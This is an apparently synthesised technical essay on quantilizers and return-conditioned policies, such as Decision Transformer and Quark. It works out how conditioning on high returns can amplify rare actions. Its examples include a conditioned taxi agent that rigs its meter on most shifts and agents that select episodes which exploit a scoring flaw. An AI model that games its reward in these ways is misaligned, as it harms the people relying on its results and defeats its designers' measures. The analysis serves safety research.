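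The system therefore has to draw its target from the tail for the agent's actual starting situation. On a weekday, the target for a threshold of 8 is always 8. A system may also draw a new target at every step, as Lee and colleagues' system does, as long as each draw comes from the tail given everything that has happened so far.

With the right tail, the cap also varies with the start. Only one weekday trajectory in ten reaches 8, so the weekday cap is 10, while the weekend cap is 2.5. The overall cap of 4 applies only if conditioning can also change the mix of starts, since four of the five selected trajectories began on a weekend. An operator who wants a cap of 4 every day has to set the top share at 0.25 and let the threshold vary. On weekdays the agent would then aim for 8 40% of the time and for 5 otherwise, with a mean return of 6.2.

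### Why the 95th percentile is not the top 5%

A 5% quantilizer draws from everything above the 95th percentile of the recorded returns. Conditioning on the exact return at that percentile does not produce a 5% quantilizer, because it selects only the lower edge of the top 5%.

In the running example, 95% of the trajectories score 9 or less, so the 95th percentile is 9. Conditioning on exactly 9 and the 5% quantilizer both have a cap of 20, but the first always selects the one trajectory that scored 9, while the second always selects the one that scored 30.

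The contrast is weaker but still present when there are many recordings and returns vary smoothly. For the driver with exponential takings, the 95th percentile is almost exactly $300. Conditioning on that exact return gives a mean of $300, compared with $400 for the 5% quantilizer, and has no finite cap. Conditioning on a band from the 94.5th to the 95.5th percentile has a cap of 100. Widening the band to the 92.5th to 97.5th percentiles lowers the cap to 20, the same as the quantilizer's, but the mean is still only $304 because the band leaves out the best 2.5% of shifts.

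A percentile target can keep the request within the range of the data. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (2025) uses one in a system that makes decisions about notifications. Some rewards, such as clicks, arrive too late to be subtracted from the target before the next decision, and a target outside a reasonable range may produce a very different return from the one requested. The model therefore learns the distribution of the return-to-go, the part of the return still to be earned, and the operator picks a quantile of that distribution as the target. Fixing the quantile at 0.95 requests an exact return. Drawing it at random between 0.95 and 1 would instead request the top 5% of returns, to the extent that the learned distribution is accurate.

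## From selected trajectories to step-by-step actions

Conditioning selects whole trajectories, but an agent acts one step at a time and can't know how an episode will end. Its choices still produce the selected trajectories in a deterministic environment, and the amplification cap holds, but in a stochastic environment the agent may do something rare far more often than the cap allows.

### One rule for both requests

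Call the people or programs that produced the recordings the demonstrators. Write h for the history so far, β(a | h) for the probability that demonstrators take action a after h, and E for the event that the episode satisfies the request. The action formula for an exact return extends, by Bayes' rule, to any such event:

π(a | h) = β(a | h) × P(E | h, a) / P(E | h).

For a threshold request, E means R ≥ r, and for an exact request it means R = r.

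The rule depends on how often demonstrators choose an action as well as on how good the action is. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example with two actions and a return of either 0 or 1. Suppose the good action succeeds 99% of the time but demonstrators choose it only 1% of the time, while the bad action succeeds 1% of the time and they choose it 99% of the time. Each action then accounts for half of the successes, so a policy conditioned on a return of exactly 1 picks each action half the time. It succeeds in 50% of episodes, compared with about 2% for the demonstrators and 99% for an agent that always picks the good action. Conditioning on any return above 0 gives the same result, because 1 is the only such return.

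### Without chance, the steps add up

A trajectory's probability is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and the environment's responses. The environment responds to the agent as it did to the demonstrators, so the policy changes a trajectory's probability only by multiplying it by P(E | h, a) / P(E | h) at each step.

Suppose the environment is deterministic, so that each action has only one possible result. Taking action a after h then leads to a single new history h′, and P(E | h′) equals P(E | h, a). The numerator at each step cancels the denominator at the next. Only the last numerator and the first denominator remain. The last numerator is 1 if the finished trajectory satisfies the request and 0 if it doesn't. The first denominator is the chance of success at the start, which is q for the threshold request and p for the exact one. The policy therefore produces each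 successful trajectory with probability D(τ)/q or D(τ)/p, exactly as if it had drawn a whole trajectory from the selected recordings. (If episodes start in different states, q and p are the shares for the actual starting state.)

A language model that writes an answer meets this condition because, as Russo points out, each of its actions appends a fragment of text to what it has already written, with no randomness in the result. The cap then applies to whole answers if the network has learned the action probabilities exactly, but a small training error can break it. Suppose the network's total log-loss per answer exceeds the ideal by 0.02. Russo can then guarantee a success rate within 10 percentage points of the ideal policy's, but the network could still write, in almost 2% of its answers, something that demonstrators write in one in a million of theirs.

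The policy also needs the full history as input. Suppose that half of the recorded taxi drivers drink wine at lunch and take the train home, while the other half drink water and drive all afternoon. A policy whose only inputs are the place and the hour has no record at one o'clock of what it drank, so on a quarter of its shifts it will drink wine and then drive, which no demonstrator did. Russo notes that recordings from a mixture of demonstrators require the history for this reason. Paster, McIlraith and Ba overlooked this requirement in an early draft of *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) and corrected their proof after other researchers found a counterexample.

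### Copying the actions without the luck

Now add chance. A taxi owner asks for at least $300 a shift. On one shift in ten, a passenger wants a long ride out of town, and the shift reaches $300 whatever else the driver does. On the other nine, the only way to reach $300 is to rig the meter, which demonstrators do on one such shift in 1,000. The top share is

q = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.1009,

so the cap is about 10.

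Nearly all the successful recordings contain a long ride, and fewer than 1% contain a rigged meter. But a novice can't make a passenger want a long ride. When no such passenger appears, the only recordings that began the same way and reached $300 are those in which the driver rigged the meter. The ratio for rigging is 1/0.001 = 1,000, which raises its probability from 0.001 to 1.

| | Demonstrators | Selected recordings | Novice following the action rule |
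|---|---|---|---|
| Long ride | 10% | 99.1% | 10% |
| Rigged meter | 0.09% | 0.89% | 90% |
| At least $300 | 10.09% | 100% | 100% |

The novice rigs the meter 1,000 times as often as the demonstrators did. If each rigged shift does 100 in damage, the expected damage is 0.09 for the demonstrators and 90 for the novice. The cost bound would have limited the novice's expected damage to 0.89. Requesting exactly $300 has the same effect if long rides and rigged meters both bring the takings to that amount.

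The action rule still limits each choice, but the limit is 1/P(E | h), which depends on what has happened so far. It is 9.9 at the start of the shift and 1,000 once the long ride has failed to appear. The product of the ratios gives the effect on a whole trajectory. For each response of the environment, define a luck factor

L = P(E | h′) / P(E | h, a),

where h′ is the history after the response. It measures how much chance improved or worsened the demonstrators' prospects. A successful trajectory becomes 1/q times as likely, divided by the product of its luck factors. The long ride has a luck factor of 1/0.1009, which cancels the 1/q, so shifts with a long ride are as common for the novice as for the demonstrators. The absence of a long ride has a luck factor of 0.001/0.1009, which raises the amplification to 1,000. Trajectories that succeed despite bad luck are therefore the ones that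 break the cap.

Russo writes that imitating the actions of successful episodes "cannot re-create the luck." Sometimes the policy also misses its target return. In a gambling game that Paster and colleagues describe, demonstrators choose equally often among three actions. One always pays 1. The other two are gambles that lose money on average, but one of them sometimes pays 1, so a policy conditioned on a return of 1 takes that gamble a third of the time. The policy's average return is −0.17, although the safe action would have returned 1 every time. More data would not help, because the policy already matches the recordings perfectly.

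### Conditioning on something luck can't change

Paster and colleagues prove that the policy reproduces the selected trajectories if learning that an episode satisfied the request reveals nothing about how the environment responded to the agent's actions. This condition is therefore sufficient for reliable success. They also state that it is necessary, but the taxi example contradicts this, since the novice reaches $300 on every shift even though conditioning raises the probability of a long ride from 10% to 99%.

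Their remedy, ESPER, trains a network to sort trajectories into groups so that a trajectory's group carries no information about chance events. It then labels each trajectory with its group's average return and trains a policy conditioned on these labels instead of the actual returns. In the gambling game, ESPER always took the sure payment, while a Decision Transformer had an average return of −0.02. In Connect Four, where the best possible average is 1, ESPER scored 0.99 and the Decision Transformer 0.80 against an opponent that moves partly at random.

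ESPER is meant to improve returns, but it also suggests a way to restore the cap. If the operator requests a group average of at least r, and the groups really are independent of chance, the policy draws from the selected groups with a cap of 1/q, where q is now the share of recordings in those groups. This is closer to Taylor's ranking by expected utility and to Carey's theory, in which each option is a whole policy.

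In the taxi example, the demonstrators behave like a mixture of a policy that never rigs the meter, with probability 0.999, and one that rigs it whenever no long ride appears, with probability 0.001. A quantilizer over these policies with a cap of 10 chooses the rigging policy 1% of the time. It therefore rigs the meter on 0.9% of shifts, ten times as often as the demonstrators, and reaches $300 on 10.9% of all shifts. The novice reached $300 every time, so nearly all of the novice's improvement came from exceeding the cap.

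### Ahead of the target and behind it

The two requests also have different effects as an episode unfolds. Suppose rewards are never negative, as with fares, and a driver has earned $300 with three hours left. Under a threshold request of $300, every continuation is a success. Both probabilities in the action rule are then 1, so the policy goes back to plain imitation of the demonstrators for the rest of the shift.

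For an exact request, the novice now has to copy only the demonstrators who earned nothing more. Suppose 95% of all demonstrators keep working at this point, 4% go home and 1% go to a bar. The novice then goes home 80% of the time and to the bar 20% of the time, each 20 times as often as the demonstrators did. Stopping is often harmless, but the exact request also makes every harmful way to stop earning more likely.

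The exact and threshold requests start to differ before the driver reaches the $300 target. At $290 near the end of a shift, a $10 fare and a $40 fare both satisfy the threshold request, while the exact request favors the $10 fare. If the driver takes the $40 fare, the total rises to $330, and no recorded shift goes from there back down to $300. The exact rule then divides zero by zero, and a trained network has to extrapolate from a negative return-to-go.

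Negative rewards would change both policies. A fine could bring a driver who had reached $300 back below it, so the threshold policy would favor actions that avoid fines. If the driver had $310, the exact policy would favor actions that lead to a $10 fine.

The further a driver is behind the target, the more strongly the threshold request can favor rare actions. Suppose that the demonstrators' takings in the last hour follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $20. A driver who is $20 short has a 37% chance of reaching the target, so no action can become more than 2.7 times as likely. For a driver who is $100 short, the chance is 0.7% and the limit is 148 times. With continuous returns, the exact request has no finite limit for either driver.

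### Why the top share at every step is not the top share of episodes

One possible remedy is to fix the share of options the agent draws from and let the return threshold vary. An agent that always draws from the top 10% of its current options never makes any single choice more than 10 times as likely as it is under the base policy. But these factors can multiply over several steps.

Taylor shows this with two independent games. In each, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its utility. The base distribution is uniform. A quantilizer with a top share of 12.5% can treat the two games as one decision and draw from all pairs of numbers that add up to at least 1.5, or it can treat them separately and draw each number from between 0.875 and 1.

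Suppose all the harm comes from pairs in which both numbers are at least 0.875. Under the base distribution, such a pair has probability 0.125 × 0.125 = 1/64. The agent that quantilizes each game separately always produces such a pair, so it multiplies the expected harm by 64. The agent that quantilizes the pair multiplies it by 8, but has a lower average total, about 1.67 instead of 1.875. Over 20 steps, an agent that takes only the top half of its options each time can make a sequence of choices about a million times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

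The threshold policy avoids this because its condition applies to the total. If it names 1 in the first game, the chance of a total of at least 1.5 rises from 12.5% to 50%, so 1 is 4 times as likely as under the base distribution. Any number from 0.5 up then reaches that total in the second game, so each of those numbers becomes twice as likely, and the pair becomes 8 times as likely. If the policy instead names 0.6 first, the chance falls to 10%, so 0.6 is 0.8 times as likely as under the base distribution. The second number must then be at least 0.9, so each number in that range becomes 10 times as likely, and the pair is again 8 times as likely.

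Separate quantilization is safe if the total harm is a sum of harms that each depend on one game, since each part then grows by at most a factor of 8. But Taylor warns against assuming that harm adds up this way. In her example, a trading program buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer records the choices as zeros and ones and, after a million of them, runs the record as a program. Each choice has a probability of one half under the base distribution, so no method can more than double that probability, but the whole sequence could still be the code of a dangerous AI.

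### Russo's theorem about conservative improvement

Russo calls success conditioning a conservative way to improve a policy. His theorem limits something different from what the amplification cap limits, so that description can hold even for a driver who rigs the meter on 90% of shifts.

The theorem concerns trust regions, which limit how far one update may move a policy. Russo measures the distance at each state with the chi-squared divergence,

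χ² = Σ β(a) × (π(a)/β(a) − 1)²,

where the sum runs over actions. This is the average squared difference between an action's amplification factor and 1. Russo proves that, among all policies within a certain average divergence from the demonstrators, the success-conditioned policy has the largest estimated improvement in the success rate. The estimate judges actions in the states that demonstrators visit and assumes that they take over again afterward. The data determine the size of the trust region, which is larger when the choice of action makes more difference to the chance of success.

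The proof uses the action rule. Subtracting 1 from an action's amplification factor gives its relative advantage, the amount the action raises the chance of success divided by the average chance. The policy therefore changes each action's probability in proportion to that advantage. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no other change of the same size gives a larger improvement. If the demonstrators take over afterward, the relative improvement at each state therefore equals the chi-squared divergence there.

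Russo illustrates the theorem with two actions that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. Demonstrators choose each half the time and succeed half the time. Conditioning on success gives the actions probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505, which raises the success rate to 0.50005. The relative improvement and the divergence are both 0.0001. The policy changes little because the two actions succeed at nearly the same rate in the recordings, and it gains only 1% of what always choosing the better action would gain. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that repeating the update converges to the best policy that uses only actions the demonstrators sometimes take. In this example, the policy would choose the better action 99% of the time after about 230 rounds.

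The same equality holds when the novice rigs the meter. On a shift without a long ride, the chance of reaching $300 rises from 0.001 to 1, so the relative improvement and the divergence are both 999. The theorem allows such a large change because measured success improves by the same relative amount. It guarantees that the success rate won't fall, but it doesn't limit harms outside the definition of success. For a return threshold, it doesn't guarantee a higher average return either, and a very high threshold can lower the average.

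The average divergence also doesn't show where the change occurs. Russo weights each state by how often it appears in successful recordings. Shifts without a long ride make up only 0.9% of these recordings, so they add about 8.9 to the average, although 90% of the novice's shifts have no long ride.

Even a small limit on chi-squared divergence can let a policy take rare actions more often than an amplification cap would. Russo shows that, under a fixed limit on the divergence, the highest probability a policy can give a rare action is proportional to the square root of the demonstrators' probability. If demonstrators take an action once in a million times and the limit is 1, the policy can take it about once in 1,000 times. A cap of 10 would allow it once in 100,000. The increase in expected cost is still at most the square root of the product of the divergence and the variance of the cost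 under the demonstrators. To use this bound, a designer must know how much the unknown costs vary, whereas the amplification cap requires only their average.

Russo suggests using the divergence as a check before deployment, since one can estimate it by comparing the two policies on successful recordings. In the taxi example, a sample of 100 successful shifts has a 41% chance of containing no rigged meter. If it contains none, the estimated divergence would be zero, even for a policy that rigs the meter nine times out of ten.

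## How trained systems make each request

An operator gives a trained system a number, whose meaning depends on how the training recordings were labeled. If each recorded action is labeled with the return that followed it, the operator is requesting exactly that return. Requesting at least that return requires labeling or selecting the recordings differently. Most return-conditioned systems are trained with exact-return labels, but their behavior often matches the requested return only loosely.

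### Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning

*Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed training agents to obey commands instead of predicting rewards. The basic command is "get so much reward within so much time." The system measures the reward it earned between two past moments, then trains a network to repeat the actions recorded in that period when commanded to earn that amount in that time.

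The formula in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) conditions each action on the return over a set number of steps being equal to the desired return, so the request is exact. The time limit narrows the selection further. Of the four taxi shifts that brought in exactly $300, perhaps only one lasted eight hours. A command for exactly $300 in eight hours would then have a cap of 100 instead of 25.

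Schmidhuber also describes a threshold command, to obtain more than a given reward. An extra input called "morethan" switches it on, and the label is then a fraction of the reward actually earned, such as half, three quarters or seven eighths. He notes that far more trajectories satisfy this command than the exact one, so each gets a lower probability. Conditioning on the threshold divides a trajectory's original probability by q rather than p.

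Training on these labels only approximates a quantilizer. With just the three fractions he lists, the label "more than $300" goes only to shifts that earned about $343, $400 or $600. For the driver with exponential takings, these shifts would make up 56%, 37% and 7% of the label's examples. They average $383, close to the quantilizer's $400, but a $310 shift would never get the label. A system could reproduce the quantilizer by drawing thresholds independently of the recordings and pairing each threshold with every recording that reaches it.

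Srivastava and colleagues built only the exact version, but they combined it with a filter that keeps a fixed number of the best episodes so far for training. The agent therefore conditions on an exact return within the top share of its own past. On a simulated moon landing, the requested and average achieved returns had a correlation of about 0.98. This means that higher requests led to higher returns, but not that the two numbers agreed, since an agent that always earned half of the requested return would have a correlation of 1.

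### Decision Transformer

Chen and colleagues label each recorded action with the return-to-go that followed it, so a target of $300 in their Decision Transformer means exactly $300. Only the labels determine whether the network learns an exact request or a threshold, since lowering the target as rewards arrive works the same way for both. A driver who has earned $120 needs exactly $180 more to reach exactly $300, and at least $180 more to reach at least $300.

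The Decision Transformer also receives the targets from earlier steps. In *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that the differences between successive targets are the rewards already received. Under standard assumptions, only the latest target matters. They removed the older targets and used the latest one to rescale the network's output signals directly. This raised the score on all nine datasets they tested from D4RL, a public collection of recordings from simulated robots. Hiding the older targets without changing how the latest one entered the network made little difference. The scores measure how well the robots performed, not how closely they followed the request.

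Earlier states and actions are more useful. When Chen and colleagues cut the history from 30 steps to one, the model's score on the Atari game Breakout fell from 267.5 to 73.9. They suggest that a longer history helps the model identify which of the recorded policies produced the actions. An agent needs this information to reproduce whole trajectories from a mixture of demonstrators.

Even a perfectly trained Decision Transformer may not draw at random from the matching recordings. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, training minimizes squared error, so the best single output is the average of the recorded actions. If half of the drivers who earned $300 steered left around a hole in the road and half steered right, the average angle would send the car into the hole. For discrete actions, Wang and colleagues' version always takes the most probable action. The cap assumes a random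 draw, so it doesn't apply in either case.

Some later systems compute the target themselves. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) describes one, Reinformer, which estimates the return-to-go by expectile regression. This method penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, which pushes the estimate toward the top of the range. If underestimates counted nine times as much, the estimate for the twenty trajectories would be 11.7. No trajectory has that return, so conditioning on exactly 11.7 would be undefined, and the network would have to interpolate between 9 and 30.

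### Filtered imitation and accepted samples

Filtered imitation makes a threshold request without giving the network a target. The designer discards the recordings below a cut-off and trains an ordinary imitator on the rest. In the version Chen and colleagues call percentile behavior cloning, the imitator trains on the top X% of timesteps, ranked by the return of their episode. If the best episodes last twice as long as the average one, the top 10% of timesteps come from 5% of the episodes, and the cap is 20 instead of 10.

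Fine-tuning a language model on accepted samples works the same way. The model writes many answers, a scoring program rates them, and the model trains on those that score above a cut-off. The base distribution is the model's own earlier output.

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) keeps the rejected samples too. It sorts all the samples by reward into equal-sized bins, trains the model with a separate label for each bin, and then requests the top bin. With five bins, this approximates a quantilizer with a top share of 0.2 and a cap of 5 relative to the pool of samples. In the main test, the language model GPT-2 continued each prompt 25 times. The training reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation from 52% to 3.5% and made the text only slightly less fluent. More bins reduced toxicity further and made the language slightly worse, as expected with a smaller top share.

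The cap of 5 doesn't apply to every prompt, because Quark ranks the samples for all prompts together. If only 2% of the continuations of an insult-provoking prompt reach the top bin, the cap for that prompt is 50. The pool also changes as the model adds new samples, so the cap isn't relative to the original GPT-2.

Quark adds a penalty for moving away from the original model, but this does little to protect against rare outputs. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities. Quark averages over the original model's output, so continuations that were rare in the original barely count. Raising a continuation's probability to one in ten adds about 0.1 to the divergence, whether it started at one in a thousand or one in a million. If the average were over the new model's output, the increases would be about 0.37 and 1.06,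 respectively.

Lu and colleagues also tried training on the top bin alone, which amounts to fine-tuning on accepted samples. The chance of a toxic continuation fell to 1.4%, but the text became much less fluent, and their measure of variety in word pairs dropped from 0.79 to 0.43. They suspect the model overfitted to the samples in that bin. If so, the model repeats some of them more often than a random draw would, and the cap fails for those samples.

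### Exponential tilting

The Multi-Game Decision Transformer of Lee and colleagues makes a third kind of request. It predicts how likely each return is, favors the higher ones by an exponential weight, draws a target and then chooses an action for that target. The weight comes from a method for guiding language models. If the predictions are accurate and the environment is deterministic, the system produces each trajectory with probability

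P*(τ) = D(τ) × e^(R(τ)/λ) / Z, where Z = E_D[e^(R/λ)].

The constant λ sets the strength of the tilt. In Lee and colleagues' system it is 12 points of return.

The same distribution solves a standard problem in reinforcement learning, which is to maximize the average return minus a penalty for departing from D:

E_P[R] − λ KL(P‖D).

Here KL(P‖D) is the average of log(P(τ)/D(τ)) over trajectories drawn from P. To find the solution, take the logarithm of the formula for P*, which gives R(τ) = λ log(P*(τ)/D(τ)) + λ log Z. Substituting this for R turns the objective into

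λ log Z − λ KL(P‖P*).

The first term doesn't depend on P, and the divergence is zero when P equals P* and positive otherwise, so the best policy is P*. Exponential tilting is therefore the best choice for a designer who wants to limit the KL divergence, just as the quantilizer is best for one who wants to limit amplification.

The twenty trajectories show how different those goals are.

| | Return of at least 8 | Tilt with λ = 12 |
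|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 12.6 | 12.4 |
| Probability of the 30 | 20% | 32% |
| Probability of a 0 | 0% | 27% |
| Largest amplification | 4 | 6.5 |
| KL divergence from D | 1.39 | 0.40 |

The mean returns are nearly equal. The tilt stays much closer to D on average because it produces many ordinary trajectories, but it raises the probability of the most suspicious trajectory more than the threshold request does. If that trajectory had scored 100 instead of 30, its probability would be 99% under the tilt and still 20% under the threshold request.

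If returns are unbounded, the tilt may have no cap. For the driver with exponential takings, a tilt with λ = $200 and a request for at least $100 both give a mean of $200. The threshold request makes no shift more than 2.7 times as likely, but the tilt makes a $1,000 shift 74 times as likely, and the factor keeps growing with the takings.

### Decision Transformer against filtered imitation

In 2021, Chen and colleagues compared their exact-return system with filtered imitation. The first row below averages eight robot-control datasets, six of them from D4RL, on a scale where 100 is an expert's score. The other rows are Atari games, where 100 is a professional player's score.

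| Benchmark | Decision Transformer | Top 10% | Top 25% | Top 40% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot control, average | 56.1 | 56.7 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 39.5 |
| Breakout | 267.5 | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 6.6 | 16.0 | 11.8 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

On robot control, imitating the top 10% of the data did as well as the Decision Transformer. (The Decision Transformer's eight listed scores average 54.9, not 56.1.) On Atari, the Decision Transformer scored far higher in Breakout and Pong. The Atari data were only 1% of a larger collection, so imitating the top 10% used about 50,000 steps of play, while the Decision Transformer trained on all 500,000.

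These results reflect the amount of training data more than the difference between exact and threshold requests. A fairer test would train two networks on all the recordings, one with threshold labels, as Schmidhuber proposed, and one with exact labels. The comparison also favored filtering in one respect, since choosing the best percentage required trying each one in the environment.

In another of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the agent had to pick up a key in one room and use it two rooms later. The return was 1 for success and 0 for failure, so requesting "exactly 1" or "at least 1" selected the same episodes. After training on 1,000 random episodes, the Decision Transformer succeeded 71.8% of the time and filtered imitation 69.9%. After 10,000 episodes, the figures were 94.6% and 95.1%. Random play succeeded 3.1% of the time, so the cap for both requests was about 32.

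Lee and colleagues found that training on all the data helped even when data were plentiful. Their model, trained on 4.1 billion steps from 41 Atari games, beat an imitator trained on only the top 10% of trajectories. However, their model used exponential tilting, so this did not test requests for an exact return.

### How exact is an exact request?

When returns are continuous, a dataset rarely contains two trajectories with the same return. A network that receives the target as an ordinary number responds similarly to similar targets, so it learns what to do for $300 partly from shifts that earned $290 or $310. A request for an exact return therefore becomes a request for a band of returns. Nobody chose or knows the band's width, which may vary between situations.

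The cap is unknown because the width is unknown. Suppose a network can't distinguish targets between $250 and $350. For the driver with exponential takings, that band contains 5.2% of shifts, so the cap is 19, almost the same as for a request for at least $300. The mean within the band is $292 rather than $300, because lower takings are more common. A network that could distinguish targets $10 apart would have a cap of about 200. A network that ignored the target would imitate the drivers and have a cap of 1.

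Chen and colleagues reported that achieved returns almost perfectly matched the requested ones on several tasks, including HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot runs. Later tests were less favorable. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* tested target returns across the whole D4RL range on nine datasets, with 30 episodes per target. The root-mean-square error between requested and achieved scores averaged 21.4 points for the Decision Transformer. It was 18.6 for *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024), which was designed to reduce this error, and 34.2 for QT, a variant that also steers toward actions with high estimated value.

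On the HalfCheetah recordings from a medium-skilled policy, the Decision Transformer's error was 29.2. If the targets run evenly from 0 to 100, a model that ignored them and always scored 50 would have an error of 28.9, so the request had almost no effect. This is partly due to the training data. A medium-skilled policy scores about a third as much as an expert, so its recordings probably contain few examples of the higher returns in the test.

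Even a low error in this test wouldn't prove that individual episodes match the request, because the test compares averages. In the running example, a policy asked for 8 could score 30 on 27% of episodes and 0 on the rest, and still average 8. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* instead defines the error as the average absolute difference between the target and each episode's return, which would be 11.7 for this policy.

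An operator can't assume that a request for an exact return excludes returns above the target. With a typical error of about 20 points, a request for 60 could produce an average of 40 or 80. The operator would have to measure the whole distribution of achieved returns for each target and each model.

Methods that improve the match do so partly by moving away from pure conditioning. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* trained a second network to estimate action values and penalized the policy when a higher request led to an action with a lower estimated value. This reduced the average error to 9.0. The paper also proves, under idealized assumptions, that the policy approaches one that maximizes the estimated value as the request grows without limit.

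Doctor, the system in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), checks actions while the agent runs. It draws several targets from a band around the requested return, generates an action for each, and takes the action whose estimated value is closest to the request. On recordings from medium-skilled policies, this check reduced the average absolute error from 26.2 to 16.2 on HalfCheetah and from 28.6 to 12.0 on a walking task. The match was still uneven in an illustration with a simple maze, where requests for 10, 40 and 80 produced returns of 37.8, 46.9 and 80.2.

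Pei and colleagues prove that the chosen action's true value differs from the requested value by at most the gap between the request and the closest true value among the candidates, plus twice the largest error in the value estimates. More candidates usually narrow that gap, and they tried up to 300. But choosing among N candidates can make a rare action up to N times as likely as it was under the network that proposed it, because the action has N chances to appear. The system chooses again at every step, so these factors can multiply over an episode.

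## What each request selects when high returns are rare

A request for a high return draws on the part of the data with the fewest recordings. What it selects depends on how far the highest returns exceed the target, who or what produced them, and how many the log contains.

### How far the tail extends above the target

Suppose returns follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A return of 145 is three standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of a return at least that high is 0.00135. Returns that reach 145 average about 149, so requesting at least 145 gives a mean return only about 4 points higher than requesting exactly 145.

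Now suppose returns follow a Pareto distribution, a common model for incomes, with a minimum of 1 and an exponent of 2. The probability of a return of at least r is then 1/r², and the density at z is 2/z³. For r = 10, the top share is 1% and the mean of the selected returns is

∫ z × (2/z³) dz / 0.01 = 0.2 / 0.01 = 20,

where the integral runs from 10 upward. The threshold request gives twice the mean return of the exact one.

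The two cases differ in their average overshoot, E[R − r | R ≥ r]. For the normal distribution, the overshoot shrinks as the target rises, from 7.9 points at a target of 115 to 3.4 at 160. For the taxi driver with exponential takings, it is always $100. For the Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, it equals the target, so a request for at least 100 gives an average return of 200. If the exponent is 1 or less, the mean return above any threshold is infinite, although the amplification cap is still 1/q.

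When returns are heavy-tailed, a few extreme episodes contribute much of the tail's average. If returns follow the Pareto distribution and the request is for at least 10, half of the selected episodes score below 14.2, while the 1% that score above 100 contribute a tenth of the mean.

The two requests can differ even when their mean returns are similar. In the normal-distribution case, the threshold request for 145 has a cap of about 740, while a band from 144 to 146 has a cap of about 1,700. The requests can also select different behavior at the same score, as when a taxi driver rigs the meter to show almost exactly $300.

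### Who produced the high returns

This example uses 10,000 recorded episodes from three sources. Of these, 9,900 are ordinary, with returns normally distributed around a mean of 50 with a standard deviation of 10. Another 90 come from skilled demonstrators, with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 5. The last 10 come from exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and each has a return of 200. The table gives the expected number of episodes each request selects.

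| Request | Ordinary | Skilled | Exploits | Total | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 70 | 225 | 88 | 10 | 323 | 31 |
| 69 to 71 | 107 | 2 | 0 | 109 | 91 |
| At least 80 | 13 | 45 | 10 | 68 | 146 |
| 79 to 81 | 9 | 14 | 0 | 23 | 432 |
| At least 90 | 0.3 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 809 |
| 89 to 91 | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4,400 |
| Exactly 200 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Top 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |

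At a target of 80, skilled episodes make up about two-thirds of what the threshold request selects and a slightly smaller share of what the band selects. The rest of the band consists of ordinary episodes that went unusually well. The threshold request also selects all ten exploits, which make up 15% of its episodes and raise its mean return from 84 to 101.

At a target of 70, ordinary episodes make up 98% of the band, so it is almost useless for finding skill. A score of 70 is rare for both skilled demonstrators, who usually score higher, and ordinary ones, who usually score lower, but ordinary episodes are 110 times as common as skilled ones. The threshold request does better because it also includes the skilled episodes that scored 75 or 80.

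Raising the threshold removes ordinary and skilled episodes but leaves all ten exploits, so their share of the selected episodes is 0.1% times the cap, the most that the cap allows. To keep exploits below 5% of draws, an operator would need to select at least the top 2% of episodes, with a threshold of about 73. Just over half of the selected episodes would then be ordinary.

At the highest returns, the two requests select the same episodes. Asking for exactly 200 or for the top 0.1% gives an agent that exploits the flaw every time. Asking for a band around 80 avoids this only because exploiting the flaw happens to return 200 rather than 80. That is a weak reason to trust a band if nobody knows what return a flaw would give.

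The average overshoot, which an operator can calculate from the returns alone, is a partial warning sign of the exploits. At thresholds of 70, 80 and 90, it rises from 9 to 21 to 89 points, whereas without the exploits it would fall from 5.6 to 3.7 to 1.9. But the overshoot also rises in a Pareto tail without exploits, so someone would still have to look at the top recordings, of which there are only ten.

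### When high returns come from luck

High returns can be misleading even if the scoring has no flaw. Russo illustrates this with a bandit, a one-step choice among "arms" that each give a random return. The demonstrators choose each of the 100 arms equally often. One arm's returns average 0.9 and seldom stray far from that. The other 99 arms average 0.5, but many of their returns are close to 0 and many are close to 1.

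Moderately high thresholds help, because the special arm nearly always reaches them and the volatile arms often don't. Very high thresholds favor the volatile arms. The most volatile arm that Russo's setup allows returns more than 0.99 about 14% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the special arm. Russo finds that such thresholds lower the average return.

If we simplify by giving all 99 volatile arms the shape in the middle of Russo's range, the demonstrators choose the special arm 1% of the time and average 0.504.

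| Target | Special arm, at least | Mean, at least | Special arm, exactly | Mean, exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 0.508 | 0.0% | 0.500 |
| 0.8 | 3.0% | 0.512 | 1.9% | 0.508 |
| 0.9 | 2.8% | 0.511 | 5.2% | 0.521 |
| 0.99 | 0.2% | 0.501 | 0.9% | 0.504 |

Raising the threshold past about 0.97 reduces the average return. Requesting exactly 0.9 or so does better than any threshold, because it favors the special arm, which reliably returns that amount, over arms that exceed it by luck. Requesting exactly 0.5 almost never selects the special arm. Neither kind of request comes close to the 0.9 average from always choosing the special arm, because that arm is so rare in the data.

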